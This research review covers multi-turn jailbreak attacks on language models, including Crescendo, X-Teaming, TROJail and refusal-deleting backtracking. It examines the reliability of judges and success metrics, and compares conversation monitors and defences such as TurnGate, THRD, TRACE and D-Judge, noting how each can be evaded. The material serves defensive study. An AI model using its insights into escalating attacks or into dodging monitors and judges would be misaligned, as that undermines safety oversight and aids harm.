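*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) tried ten features, including "consistent", "relevant" and "useful". It kept "specific" and "convincing" because a statistical procedure for choosing predictors gave those two the most consistently high weights on a set of 15 prompts. The final score therefore has no separate term for coherence or relevance. It doesn't check facts either, so the over-salted cake recipe could score well.

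A classifier returns a number, and the researchers choose a cut-off, such as 0.9 for TROJail. Xiong and colleagues checked that choice by comparing several classifiers with GPT-4o on 100 replies from each of three collections. The HarmBench classifier's agreement with GPT-4o hardly changed between cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.9, and at 0.9 it was 82%, 95% and 82%. For a StrongREJECT scorer, the higher cut-off raised agreement on two collections but lowered it from 77% to 65% on the third. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because GPT-4o also makes mistakes.

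### Judge errors

Some judges miss successful jailbreaks because of their own safety training, which is why Crescendo has a second judge. Mu ran five of the six judges in the comparison on an "uncensored" model, which is less likely to refuse to handle harmful text. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported more generally that automatic scorers did not always follow their own criteria.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automatic judges with the majority votes of human annotators on 596 replies. A dedicated classifier found 97.4% of the successes, but 16.5% of the replies it marked as successful had actually failed, so it would report about 17% more successes than the annotators did. Three chat models prompted to act as judges wrongly marked fewer replies as successful, but found only 6% to 65% of the real successes.

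In Mu's comparison, the most accurate judge was JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of replies in one collection and 95.2% in a second. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, reached 85.5% on the second collection, where a judge that rejected every reply would have been right 78% of the time. Over a third of the replies that JailbreakBench marked as successes were not successes. The JADES team also built the first collection, which may favour their method, but JADES led on the second as well.

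These errors affect a comparison between two histories. Let $\alpha$ be the share of failed attacks that a judge wrongly counts as successes and $\beta$ the share of real successes that it misses. If the true success rate is $\pi$, the judge will on average report:

$$\text{ASR} = (1 - \beta)\,\pi + \alpha\,(1 - \pi)$$

*ATTCK-R* (2026) tested judges on 279 attack conversations and estimated $\alpha$ at 0.12 and $\beta$ at 0.15 for the best judge. With those values, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as 48.5%, and a true rate of 30% as 33.9%. A deletion that lowered the true rate by 20 points would appear to lower it by 14.6. The researchers estimated the resulting error in the ASR at about 2.5 points, but by this formula the error is that small only for true rates between roughly 35% and 54%. A true rate of 10% would be measured as 19.3%.

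The formula also assumes that the judge is equally reliable for both histories. Deleting context may produce odd or off-topic replies that are harder to judge. If $\alpha$ rose to 0.30 for the shortened conversations, their true rate of 30% would be measured as 46.5%, and the 20-point drop as only two points.

Judges get worse on unfamiliar material. A human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did no better than chance, on average, when replies differed from ordinary ones in ways typical of attacks. Mu's figures are much better, so a judge's accuracy on one collection is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. A removal study would need human labels for a sample of replies from both the full and the shortened conversations.

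In many multi-turn attacks, the judge also scores replies during the attack, and the attack model uses those scores to choose its next step. A scoring error can therefore change the conversation as well as the final count of successes, and a defender could try to mislead the judge.

### Success within several attempts

Many studies count a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is:

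$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula need not fit attacks that adapt as they go.

Allowing more attempts raises the ASR and changes how large the effect of a deletion looks. In the earlier example, an attempt succeeds 20% of the time with a refusal left in the history and 30% of the time without it.

| Attempts per request | ASR with the refusal | ASR without it | Difference |
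|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| 3 | 49% | 66% | 17 points |
| 10 | 89% | 97% | 8 points |

The effect on a single attempt is the same in every row, but a study with three attempts would report almost twice the benefit of a study with one. A study with ten attempts would report less benefit than either, because most requests would succeed anyway.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 12% of failed replies as successful and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed at least once within three attempts in 32% of cases, and within ten attempts in 72%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes some of the reported gains of best-of-N jailbreaking, which keeps trying variations of a prompt, to such errors.

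Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition without any attack by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old model, 100 times each in their original wording. A phrase search found at least one success for every request, a trained classifier for 80% of them, and the StrongREJECT-style judge for 50%. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%. Some of the replies that passed the phrase search were incoherent text containing words from the request. The researchers recommend giving unmodified requests the same number of attempts as the attack, which would also be a sensible baseline for replays.

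### TROJail's two scores

Removing a refusal can conflict with keeping the conversation on its subject. Messages close to the harmful request tend to keep the replies relevant but are more likely to trigger a refusal, and harmless messages may let the conversation drift. Xiong and colleagues score each turn on both problems and use the two scores as feedback when training TROJail's attack model.

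For turn $t$ of a trajectory with $n$ turns, let $r_t$ be the target's reply, $T$ the original harmful request and $J$ the judge. The first score penalises messages that trigger a refusal:

$$h_1(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the target refuses} \\ J(r_t, T) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second rewards relevance to the original request:

$$h_2(t) = \frac{t}{n}\,\cos\big(e(T),\, e(r_t)\big)$$

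Here $e$ turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The factor $t/n$ gives later turns more weight. With a cosine of 0.6, the second turn of five would score 0.24 and the fifth 0.6.

Xiong and colleagues trained versions of the attack with and without each score and ran them against Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model. They allowed three attempts per request and averaged the attack success rate over three sets of requests.

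| Scores used for each turn | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Both | 77.75% |
| Refusal penalty only | 75.50% |
| Relevance only | 70.43% |
| Neither | 65.39% |

Removing the refusal penalty led to a drop of 7.3 points, and removing relevance led to a drop of 2.3. Removing both led to a drop of 12.4, more than the two separate drops combined, which suggests that each score partly makes up for the absence of the other.

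On this evidence, avoiding refusals mattered more than staying on topic. But $h_1$ also rises with the harmfulness of the reply, so part of its benefit may come from encouraging progress towards the goal. The versions also differ in what the attack model learned to write, so the table can't show the effect of deleting a refusal from a finished conversation.

In a separate test, Xiong and colleagues inserted an extra message at the start or in the middle of existing attacks and left the other messages unchanged. Moderately harmful insertions raised the judge's average score for the final reply, but the most harmful ones lowered it well below its original level. They attribute the fall to the target's refusal mechanisms. This fits the view that a refusal makes the rest of the attack less effective, though a very harmful message may also make the target respond more cautiously even without a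 refusal.

They also found that relevance rose steadily through successful attacks, while the judge's harmfulness score jumped only at the last turn. So an early turn could score low on harmfulness and still move the conversation towards its goal. Only a deletion test could show whether the attack needed that turn.

The relevance score compares each reply with the original request, not with the message just before it, so it doesn't measure coherence. A reply that jumps abruptly to the forbidden subject would score high, and a refusal that repeats the subject could too.

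### The path of a conversation

PsychoPass, the early-warning method by Ozmen and Majumdar, describes how a conversation moves. It converts each message to an embedding $v_i$ and treats the conversation as a path through those points. For $N$ messages, the main measures are:

- Path length, $L = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \lVert v_{i+1} - v_i \rVert$, the sum of the distances between neighbouring messages.
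- Displacement, $D = \lVert v_N - v_1 \rVert$, the distance between the first and last messages, which measures overall drift.
- Directness, $D/L$, which is 1 for a straight path and lower for a winding one.
- Circularity, which compares how much the messages' distances from the path's centre vary with the average distance. Ozmen and Majumdar read it as a tendency to return to earlier ground.

If a conversation takes three steps of length 2 and ends at a distance of 3 from where it began, its path length is 6, its displacement is 3 and its directness is 0.5.

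A classifier using these and several measures of timing separated successful from failed Crescendo attacks almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Nearly all of that separation came from the number of turns, because successful attacks stop early and failed ones run to the limit. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Circularity did not reliably help distinguish successful from failed attacks when length was equal.

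None of these measures shows how coherent a conversation is. Two neighbouring messages can be close together because one answers the other or because one repeats it, and a straight path can lead away from the original request. Ozmen and Majumdar trained the classifier to predict whether an attack succeeded, and they had no ratings of how coherent the conversations were. They also left backtracked exchanges out of the recorded paths, so the data can't show how a refusal changes a path's direction or what effect deleting the refusal has.

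Applying the measures to a removal experiment would raise the length problem again. Deleting turns usually shortens a path regardless of what the turns contained, so the experiment would have to compare conversations with the same number of turns.

### Whether the output is useful

A judge can rate a dangerous answer as convincing without knowing whether it is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers, mainly in mathematics and biology. They made models refuse these subjects, for example through instructions or extra training, and then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

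$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as wrong answers. If a model got 90% of the questions right originally and 45% of those it answered under a jailbreak, the tax would be 50%.

The tests used models from 2024, mostly versions of Llama 3.1. Attacks that were similarly successful at getting past refusals reduced the accuracy of the answers by very different amounts. Some attacks that heavily rewrote the question cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the context with invented dialogues in which the model answers forbidden questions, reduced accuracy very little, so a long history doesn't necessarily make the answers worse.

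Newer, more capable models lose less of their capability when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, compared with 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Accuracy fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

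Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to reduce accuracy more. This doesn't show that a shorter conversation gives better answers, because these jailbreaks used fixed templates, and 19 of the 28 hid the question in a cipher. None adapted its messages to the target's replies as Crescendo does. How much a shortened multi-turn attack reduces accuracy is still unknown, but the same method could measure it by making a model refuse questions with known answers, running the attack with the full and the shortened history, and comparing the accuracy.

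### What the removal studies scored

The main removal experiments used quite different outcomes.

| Study | What it scored | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues (skipping turns) | Probability that the reply begins with "Sure" | The model is about to comply |
| Jordan | Two judges' labels for the final reply | The model gave the requested opinion |
| Tang and colleagues | A five-point judge | The reply fulfilled the harmful request |
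| Wei and colleagues | A five-point judge or a classifier | The replay recovered the original score |
| He and colleagues | Harmfulness from 0 to 1 | The new final reply was still harmful |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | Completeness from 0 to 5 | The judge considered the instructions usable |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues (cutting context) | A probe's reading of a fixed reply | The model represented the reply as harmful |

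None of these studies reports a separate score for coherence, so we can only infer it from success. The usual judges couldn't have measured coherence, because all six in Mu's comparison assess a reply against the harmful request alone, and Jordan's judges didn't see the earlier turns either. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues came closest to measuring usefulness, but they relied on a judge's opinion of the instructions.

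If the target fully answers the original request after a deletion, it is reasonable to infer that the remaining conversation was coherent, because it must have contained enough information for the target to understand the request. A failure is harder to interpret, because the target may have refused or may not have known what the user meant. The attacks that became safe when He and colleagues deleted a turn could include both kinds of failure. Jordan's strict rule likewise grouped requests for clarification with refusals.

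Researchers could measure coherence directly by showing human raters the shortened history and the next user message, without the reply, and asking what the message refers to. They could then sort the failed replies into refusals, requests for clarification and answers to the wrong question. In the bakery example, the raters would not be able to tell which "second layer" the user meant, so the answer about the atmosphere would count as a lost reference and not as evidence that the assistant had become more cautious.

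## Can a defender protect a model by cutting or filtering the conversation?

A defender can try to stop a multi-turn jailbreak by removing earlier turns so that the attack can't build on them. The opposite approach is to keep every turn and check the whole conversation for signs of escalation.

### Removing the history

Russinovich and Salem note that the Crescendo attack doesn't work on a system that keeps no history, which is the argument for removing parts of a conversation. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which describes an attack on models that handle images as well as text, suggests the milder step of capping conversation length. Microsoft capped the length of Bing chats in February 2023, but that doesn't show whether a cap prevents jailbreaks, which would require comparing the same attacks with and without it.

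If a system keeps no conversation history, users can still supply it themselves. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted five whole Crescendo conversations into single messages, one per message, four still worked. But pasting helps the defender by putting the whole escalation in one message, where an ordinary filter can check it.

### What a window of recent turns would leave

Most products can't drop the whole history, so a more realistic defence would keep only the last few turns. The effective horizon gives a rough idea of how well this would work. If the defence keeps the last $w$ user messages, an attack with an effective horizon of $w$ or less could still reach its original score.

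Wei and colleagues report an average ratio of 0.512 for five-turn X-Teaming attacks, or 2.56 messages. They don't give the full distribution, but the average limits how many attacks can need a long history. Every attack needs at least one message. If a share $p$ of them need more than $w$, then:

$$p\,(w+1) + (1-p) \le 2.56 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le \frac{1.56}{w}$$

| User messages kept | Attacks that could still work |
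|---|---|
| 2 | At least 22% |
| 3 | At least 48% |
| 4 | At least 61% |
| 5 | All |

These shares are minimums, and the true ones could be much higher. They have the same weaknesses as the horizon measurements, including replays that succeeded by chance and the exclusion of attacks that no replay recovered. Still, about half or more of these attacks could succeed against a window of three messages, even though nobody designed them to get past a window.

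A window that moves with the conversation would probably protect less than the table suggests. Unlike a replay, it keeps the original recent replies, some of which the target wrote while it could still read the turns that have since been dropped. Crescendo messages often ask the target to extend its last reply, so each reply can carry forward material from the opening turns.

A shorter history may even help the attacker, as it did when Wei and colleagues continued failed attacks. But the attacker chose where to cut in that test, so a defender's window, which would cut at a fixed distance, might not help the attacker in the same way.

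### Deleting suspect turns or summarising them

A defender could instead delete only the turns that look dangerous. Refused turns are the easiest to find, but deleting them is probably the worst choice because it leaves the same history as backtracking.

Deleting turns the target answered is more promising, given the deletion test by He and colleagues. But a defender would have to find the right turn, which is hard when the early messages look safe to a classifier.

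A summary would keep more of what ordinary users need. It might also keep what the attacker needs, as the M2S rewrites often did, though a neutral summary might preserve less of the attack. A defender would have to test this by running the same attacks with the full history and with the summary.

Any of these cuts would also hurt harmless users. If someone mentions a nut allergy in the first message and asks for a restaurant ten turns later, the model can't account for the allergy once that message is gone. Cutting could also remove a user's early mention that they are fourteen, which would have made the model more careful. Neither Russinovich and Salem nor Wei and colleagues measured this harm.

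### Blocking the reply that completes the harm

In July 2025, Russinovich and Salem wrote that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. Several groups have since built defences that analyse the whole conversation.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor called TurnGate. It holds back each reply before the user receives it, reads the whole conversation along with that reply, and either passes the reply or replaces it with a refusal. The aim is to block at the first turn where the user would have enough information to cause the harm. For a harmful goal $g$, this turn is:

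$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\,\}$$

Here $x_t$ is the conversation up to and including the reply about to be sent, and Suff is 1 if that is enough for a capable person to achieve the goal. Blocking before Suff reaches 1 refuses someone who might be harmless, while after that turn the user already has enough to achieve the goal. The right turn to block depends on the model's replies, because the same questions can lead to general remarks in one conversation and usable detail in another.

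To train the monitor, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, and 8,000 harmless ones with the same technical vocabulary. The table compares TurnGate with three other monitors on held-out conversations. A miss means the monitor blocked too late or never.

| Monitor | What it reads | Harmless conversations passed | Harmful conversations missed |
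|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Whole conversation and waiting reply | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | Whole conversation and waiting reply | 82.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | User messages only | 64.8% | 41.2% |
| TurnGate | Whole conversation and waiting reply | 83.4% | 17.7% |

TurnGate has only four billion parameters, yet it missed far fewer attacks than GPT-5.2 did with the same text. A monitor evidently needs training on where harm becomes possible, as well as access to the whole conversation. We can't tell from the table how much the replies contribute, because it doesn't include a version of TurnGate trained without them.

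TurnGate blocked at exactly the right turn in 41.4% of harmful conversations and too early in 40.9%. How well it works also depends on the subjects it was trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity.

Shen and colleagues also tested the monitor against an attacker who could backtrack or try another route after being blocked. The attack success rate rose from 26% after one round of attempts to just under 68% after five, so the monitor ultimately stopped only about a third of attacks. If every round had an independent 26% chance of success, the rate after five rounds would be 78%, so some requests stayed hard for the attacker despite repeated attempts.

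### Adding up risk over several turns

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use prompted language models instead of a trained monitor. One check scores the current message from 1 to 5. Another reads the conversation so far for signs of escalation. A third checks whether the model's last reply could help someone cause harm, and its verdict counts at the next turn. The risk score at turn $i$ is:

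$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right)\Omega_{i-1}$$

$R_i$ is the score for the current message, and $\Omega_{i-1}$ combines the warnings from the history and the last reply. The bracket gives those warnings full weight when the message looks harmless and no weight when its score is already 5. The system refuses if the total is above 3.5. For example, suppose a message scores 2, which would normally get an answer. If the combined warning from earlier turns is 2.4, the total is 2 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 3.8, and the system refuses. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in that conversation.

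X-Teaming succeeded on 86.7% of HarmBench requests against an undefended Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, and on 1.59% with the full defence. Ma and colleagues then removed parts of the defence.

| Version of the defence | ASR |
|---|---|
| Full | 1.59% |
| Without the lasting refusal | 5.15% |
| Without the check of the last reply | 17.07% |
| Without the score for the current message | 25.37% |
| Without the history analysis | 26.07% |
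| Without the history analysis and reply check | 33.30% |

This is fairly direct evidence that a defence stops fewer attacks when it reads less of the conversation. But history provides only part of the protection, since scoring the current message without the history analysis or reply check still cut the success rate by 53 points. Removing the history analysis also leaves the defence with one fewer check, so part of the loss may come from having fewer chances to detect an attack.

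The order of the turns mattered little. In a separate test with another attack, shuffling the history before the analysis raised the success rate by less than one point. The recurring subjects seem to reveal the attack even out of order.

The defence is slow, at about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single graphics card. Reading the history takes up most of that time. Ma and colleagues caution that attacks designed against its prompts or scoring may work better than the ones they tested.

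### Training the model to reason about the conversation

As a defence, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a structured assessment before each reply. The model lists any of eleven signs of manipulation it finds, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority, and rates the plausibility of both a harmless and a harmful reading of the user's intent. It then gives the conversation a risk score and chooses to answer, answer cautiously or decline.

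The training data included 4,000 attack conversations from five methods, 2,400 harmless ones and 600 on sensitive but harmless subjects. Miah and colleagues tested the model on 120 other harmful requests with seven attacks. The average attack success rate was 14.5%, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model and 31.4% for STAIR, the strongest of six other defences. STAIR did slightly better against Crescendo, which succeeded 10.0% of the time against STAIR and 14.2% against Miah and colleagues' model.

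Two of the seven attacks were missing from the training data, so they are a fairer test of the defence. Their success rate fell from about 65% to 20%, while the rate for the five attacks in the training data fell from 79% to about 13%. The defence therefore also works against new attacks, though less well. The same training lowered the average success rate against Qwen3 8B, a newer model, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

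The model detected signs of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and 85% by the seventh. Miah and colleagues take this as evidence that the signs build up over the conversation. But part of the rise could occur because attacks that succeed early never reach a seventh turn, so the conversations that last that long are mostly ones in which the model has been resisting.

### Harmless conversations refused by mistake

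The three defences measured their cost to harmless users in different ways.

| Defence | Harmless test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | Conversations on chemistry and cybersecurity | Blocked 16.6% |
| THRD on Llama 3 8B | Single prompts | Refusals rose from 16.0% to 18.8% |
| THRD on Qwen2.5 7B | Single prompts | Refusals rose from 9.6% to 12.4% |
| TRACE on Llama 3.1 8B | Single prompts | Full answers went from 93.0% to 93.3% |
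| STAIR on Llama 3.1 8B | Single prompts | Full answers fell from 93.0% to 53.1% |

TurnGate seems to disrupt harmless use the most, but its test was also the hardest. Tests that use single prompts can't show how often a defence mistakes an ordinary conversation for escalation, because there are no earlier turns. TRACE found almost no signs of manipulation in harmless conversations, which is encouraging, but that result doesn't measure how often harmless requests were refused.

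Testing THRD on single prompts also doesn't measure the effect of its lasting refusal. If each harmless message independently had a 1% chance of triggering a refusal, 18% of harmless twenty-turn conversations would trigger one and stay blocked from then on. Ma and colleagues accept that a lasting refusal may be too strict for a general-purpose assistant.

Even a fairly accurate monitor can block mostly harmless conversations, because attacks are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 conversations on TurnGate's subjects are attacks. At the measured rates, the monitor would stop about 8 of the attacks and block about 1,660 harmless conversations. Conversations about other subjects would probably cause fewer false alarms, since the harmless conversations in the test were chosen to resemble attacks.

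### Detection from gradients

A provider with access to a model's parameters can look for signs that a prompt is unsafe in how the model responds internally. GradSafe, a method for single prompts, pairs the prompt with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which describes how the parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. It then compares the gradient's direction with the typical direction for unsafe prompts.

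Sheta and colleagues extended this to conversations by scoring a sliding window of user messages and keeping the highest score. With a window of three messages, the detector separated 537 human-written jailbreaks from artificial harmless conversations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. Against 2,000 real harmless conversations, the AUROC fell to 0.76. A cut-off chosen on the artificial conversations flagged more than 90% of the real harmless ones.

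On Llama 3.1 8B, the detector worked best with a window of one message, and its performance fell as the window grew. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, where the harmless messages in a long window obscure the unsafe one. On Qwen2.5 7B, the detector performed close to chance and did best with the full history.

The detector behind the Llama result still scans every user message in the conversation, so an alarming message near the start counts even if the latest ones look harmless. The result therefore doesn't clearly support forgetting. The detector also never reads the model's replies, which may explain why it failed on Crescendo, where most of the harmful content is in the replies.

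### A short reward window and a short memory

Wei and colleagues retrained TurnGate with a change that sounds like forgetting. During training, the monitor receives a reward or penalty for each decision to pass or block. In the original method, the training signal for a decision also includes the rewards from every later turn. The new versions included only the next $K$ turns:

$$A_i^{(K)} = \sum_{j=i}^{\min(i+K,\,T)} r_j$$

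They measured performance with an F1 score, which combines the share of harmless conversations allowed through with a score for stopping harmful ones. Blocking a harmful conversation at exactly the right turn earns full credit, and blocking it early earns partial credit. After they chose the best cut-off for each version on separate data, the versions' F1 scores had a standard deviation of only 0.16%. Even $K = 0$, where each decision depends only on its own reward, did almost as well as the original. With TurnGate's usual cut-off, though, longer windows generally did better.

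This doesn't show that a defence can work with less of the conversation, because every version of the monitor read all of it up to the current turn. $K$ limits which rewards shape a decision during training and doesn't change what the monitor reads.

Later rewards might add little because the training data already identifies the turn where harm becomes possible, so the immediate reward is enough to show whether passing or blocking was right. To find out how much history a monitor needs, researchers would have to train versions that read only the last few turns and compare them at the same false-alarm rate.

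### Misleading the attacker's judge

A third defence leaves the turns in place and rewords the replies to mislead the judge that guides many automated attacks. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite every reply so that it keeps its meaning but sounds more harmful to a judge. A separate check compares the two versions and triggers another rewrite if the meaning has changed.

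The attacker's judge may then give a high score to a message that achieved nothing, or mark the attack as successful and end it. Gong and colleagues tested this defence on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with 159 HarmBench requests and five multi-turn attacks. They scored the original reply where each attack ended, so that their own rewriting would not distort the results. The defence lowered the average success rate from 58.3% to 8.6%, while the best of the other defences they tested lowered it to 40.4%. Crescendo's success rate fell from 81.8% to 12.0%, and X-Teaming's from 73.0% to 17.0%.

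Some of this depends on the attacker stopping too soon. When the researchers let X-Teaming continue after the judge gave its top score, 30.8% of attacks succeeded. That figure is probably a better estimate of how often a persistent attacker would succeed, and a person reading the replies might notice when one sounds alarming but has no real content.

The drop in attack success also depends on which model the attacker uses as a judge. With a four-point scale, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 51.6% to 6.4% when the judge was GPT-4o, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when it was GPT-5.4.

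Ordinary users would also receive the rewritten replies. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, GPT-4's score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. A language model scores this test, so the alarming wording may have lowered the result unfairly. Accuracy at following precise instructions barely changed.

Gong and colleagues state that the defence is unlikely to work against prompts an attacker has already prepared on other models. Those prompts need no feedback from the protected model, and neither do the replays in the horizon study. The rewriting also keeps the meaning, so it does not remove harmful content once the target has produced it.

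### Keeping a record of deleted turns

A defence that reads only the conversation history the developer sends can miss an attacker who backtracks, because backtracking removes the refused exchange from that history. One of the signs TRACE looks for is a user who keeps pushing after a refusal, which would be hard to recognise without the refusal.

A provider could close this gap by storing each exchange as it happens and giving the monitor that record, without changing the target's context. Jordan found that a refusal in the target's history can make some models more willing to help with a smaller request, so it helps that the monitor could use the refusal as a warning without the target reading it again.

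The lasting refusal in THRD is a very simple record of this kind, storing only the fact that the system has refused once. Attacks succeeded more often without it, and Ma and colleagues conclude that attackers try to recover after a refusal. The test supports remembering refusals within a conversation, but it didn't compare a monitor that has the deleted turns with one that doesn't. The TurnGate results suggest that such a record could help most when attackers have more rounds in which to backtrack, since the extra rounds raised the attack's success by over 40 points.

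*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can check both stored and live conversations. The monitor turns each exchange into a list of facts, such as whether the user has set a harmful goal and whether the model gave substantial help, and applies ten fixed rules to them. Every alarm identifies the rule and the turns that triggered it, so a reviewer can check the decision. All ten rules require evidence from the model's replies, so a refused request can't raise an alarm on its own, but it might still supply half of the evidence if the model later helps with the same goal.

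Storing deleted turns can reduce users' privacy. People edit messages to fix typing errors or take back something private, and the provider would be keeping text they thought was gone. Developers may also remove a refusal for innocent reasons, such as following Anthropic's advice after a classifier stops a response. A provider could reduce the privacy risk by keeping only a count of refusals or a risk score, but a monitor would then have less information to work with.

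A fair test would run the same backtracking attacks against two copies of a monitor, only one of which can see the deleted turns. The test would also need harmless conversations with ordinary edits and retries, because the monitor that sees deleted turns is most likely to mistake these for attacks.
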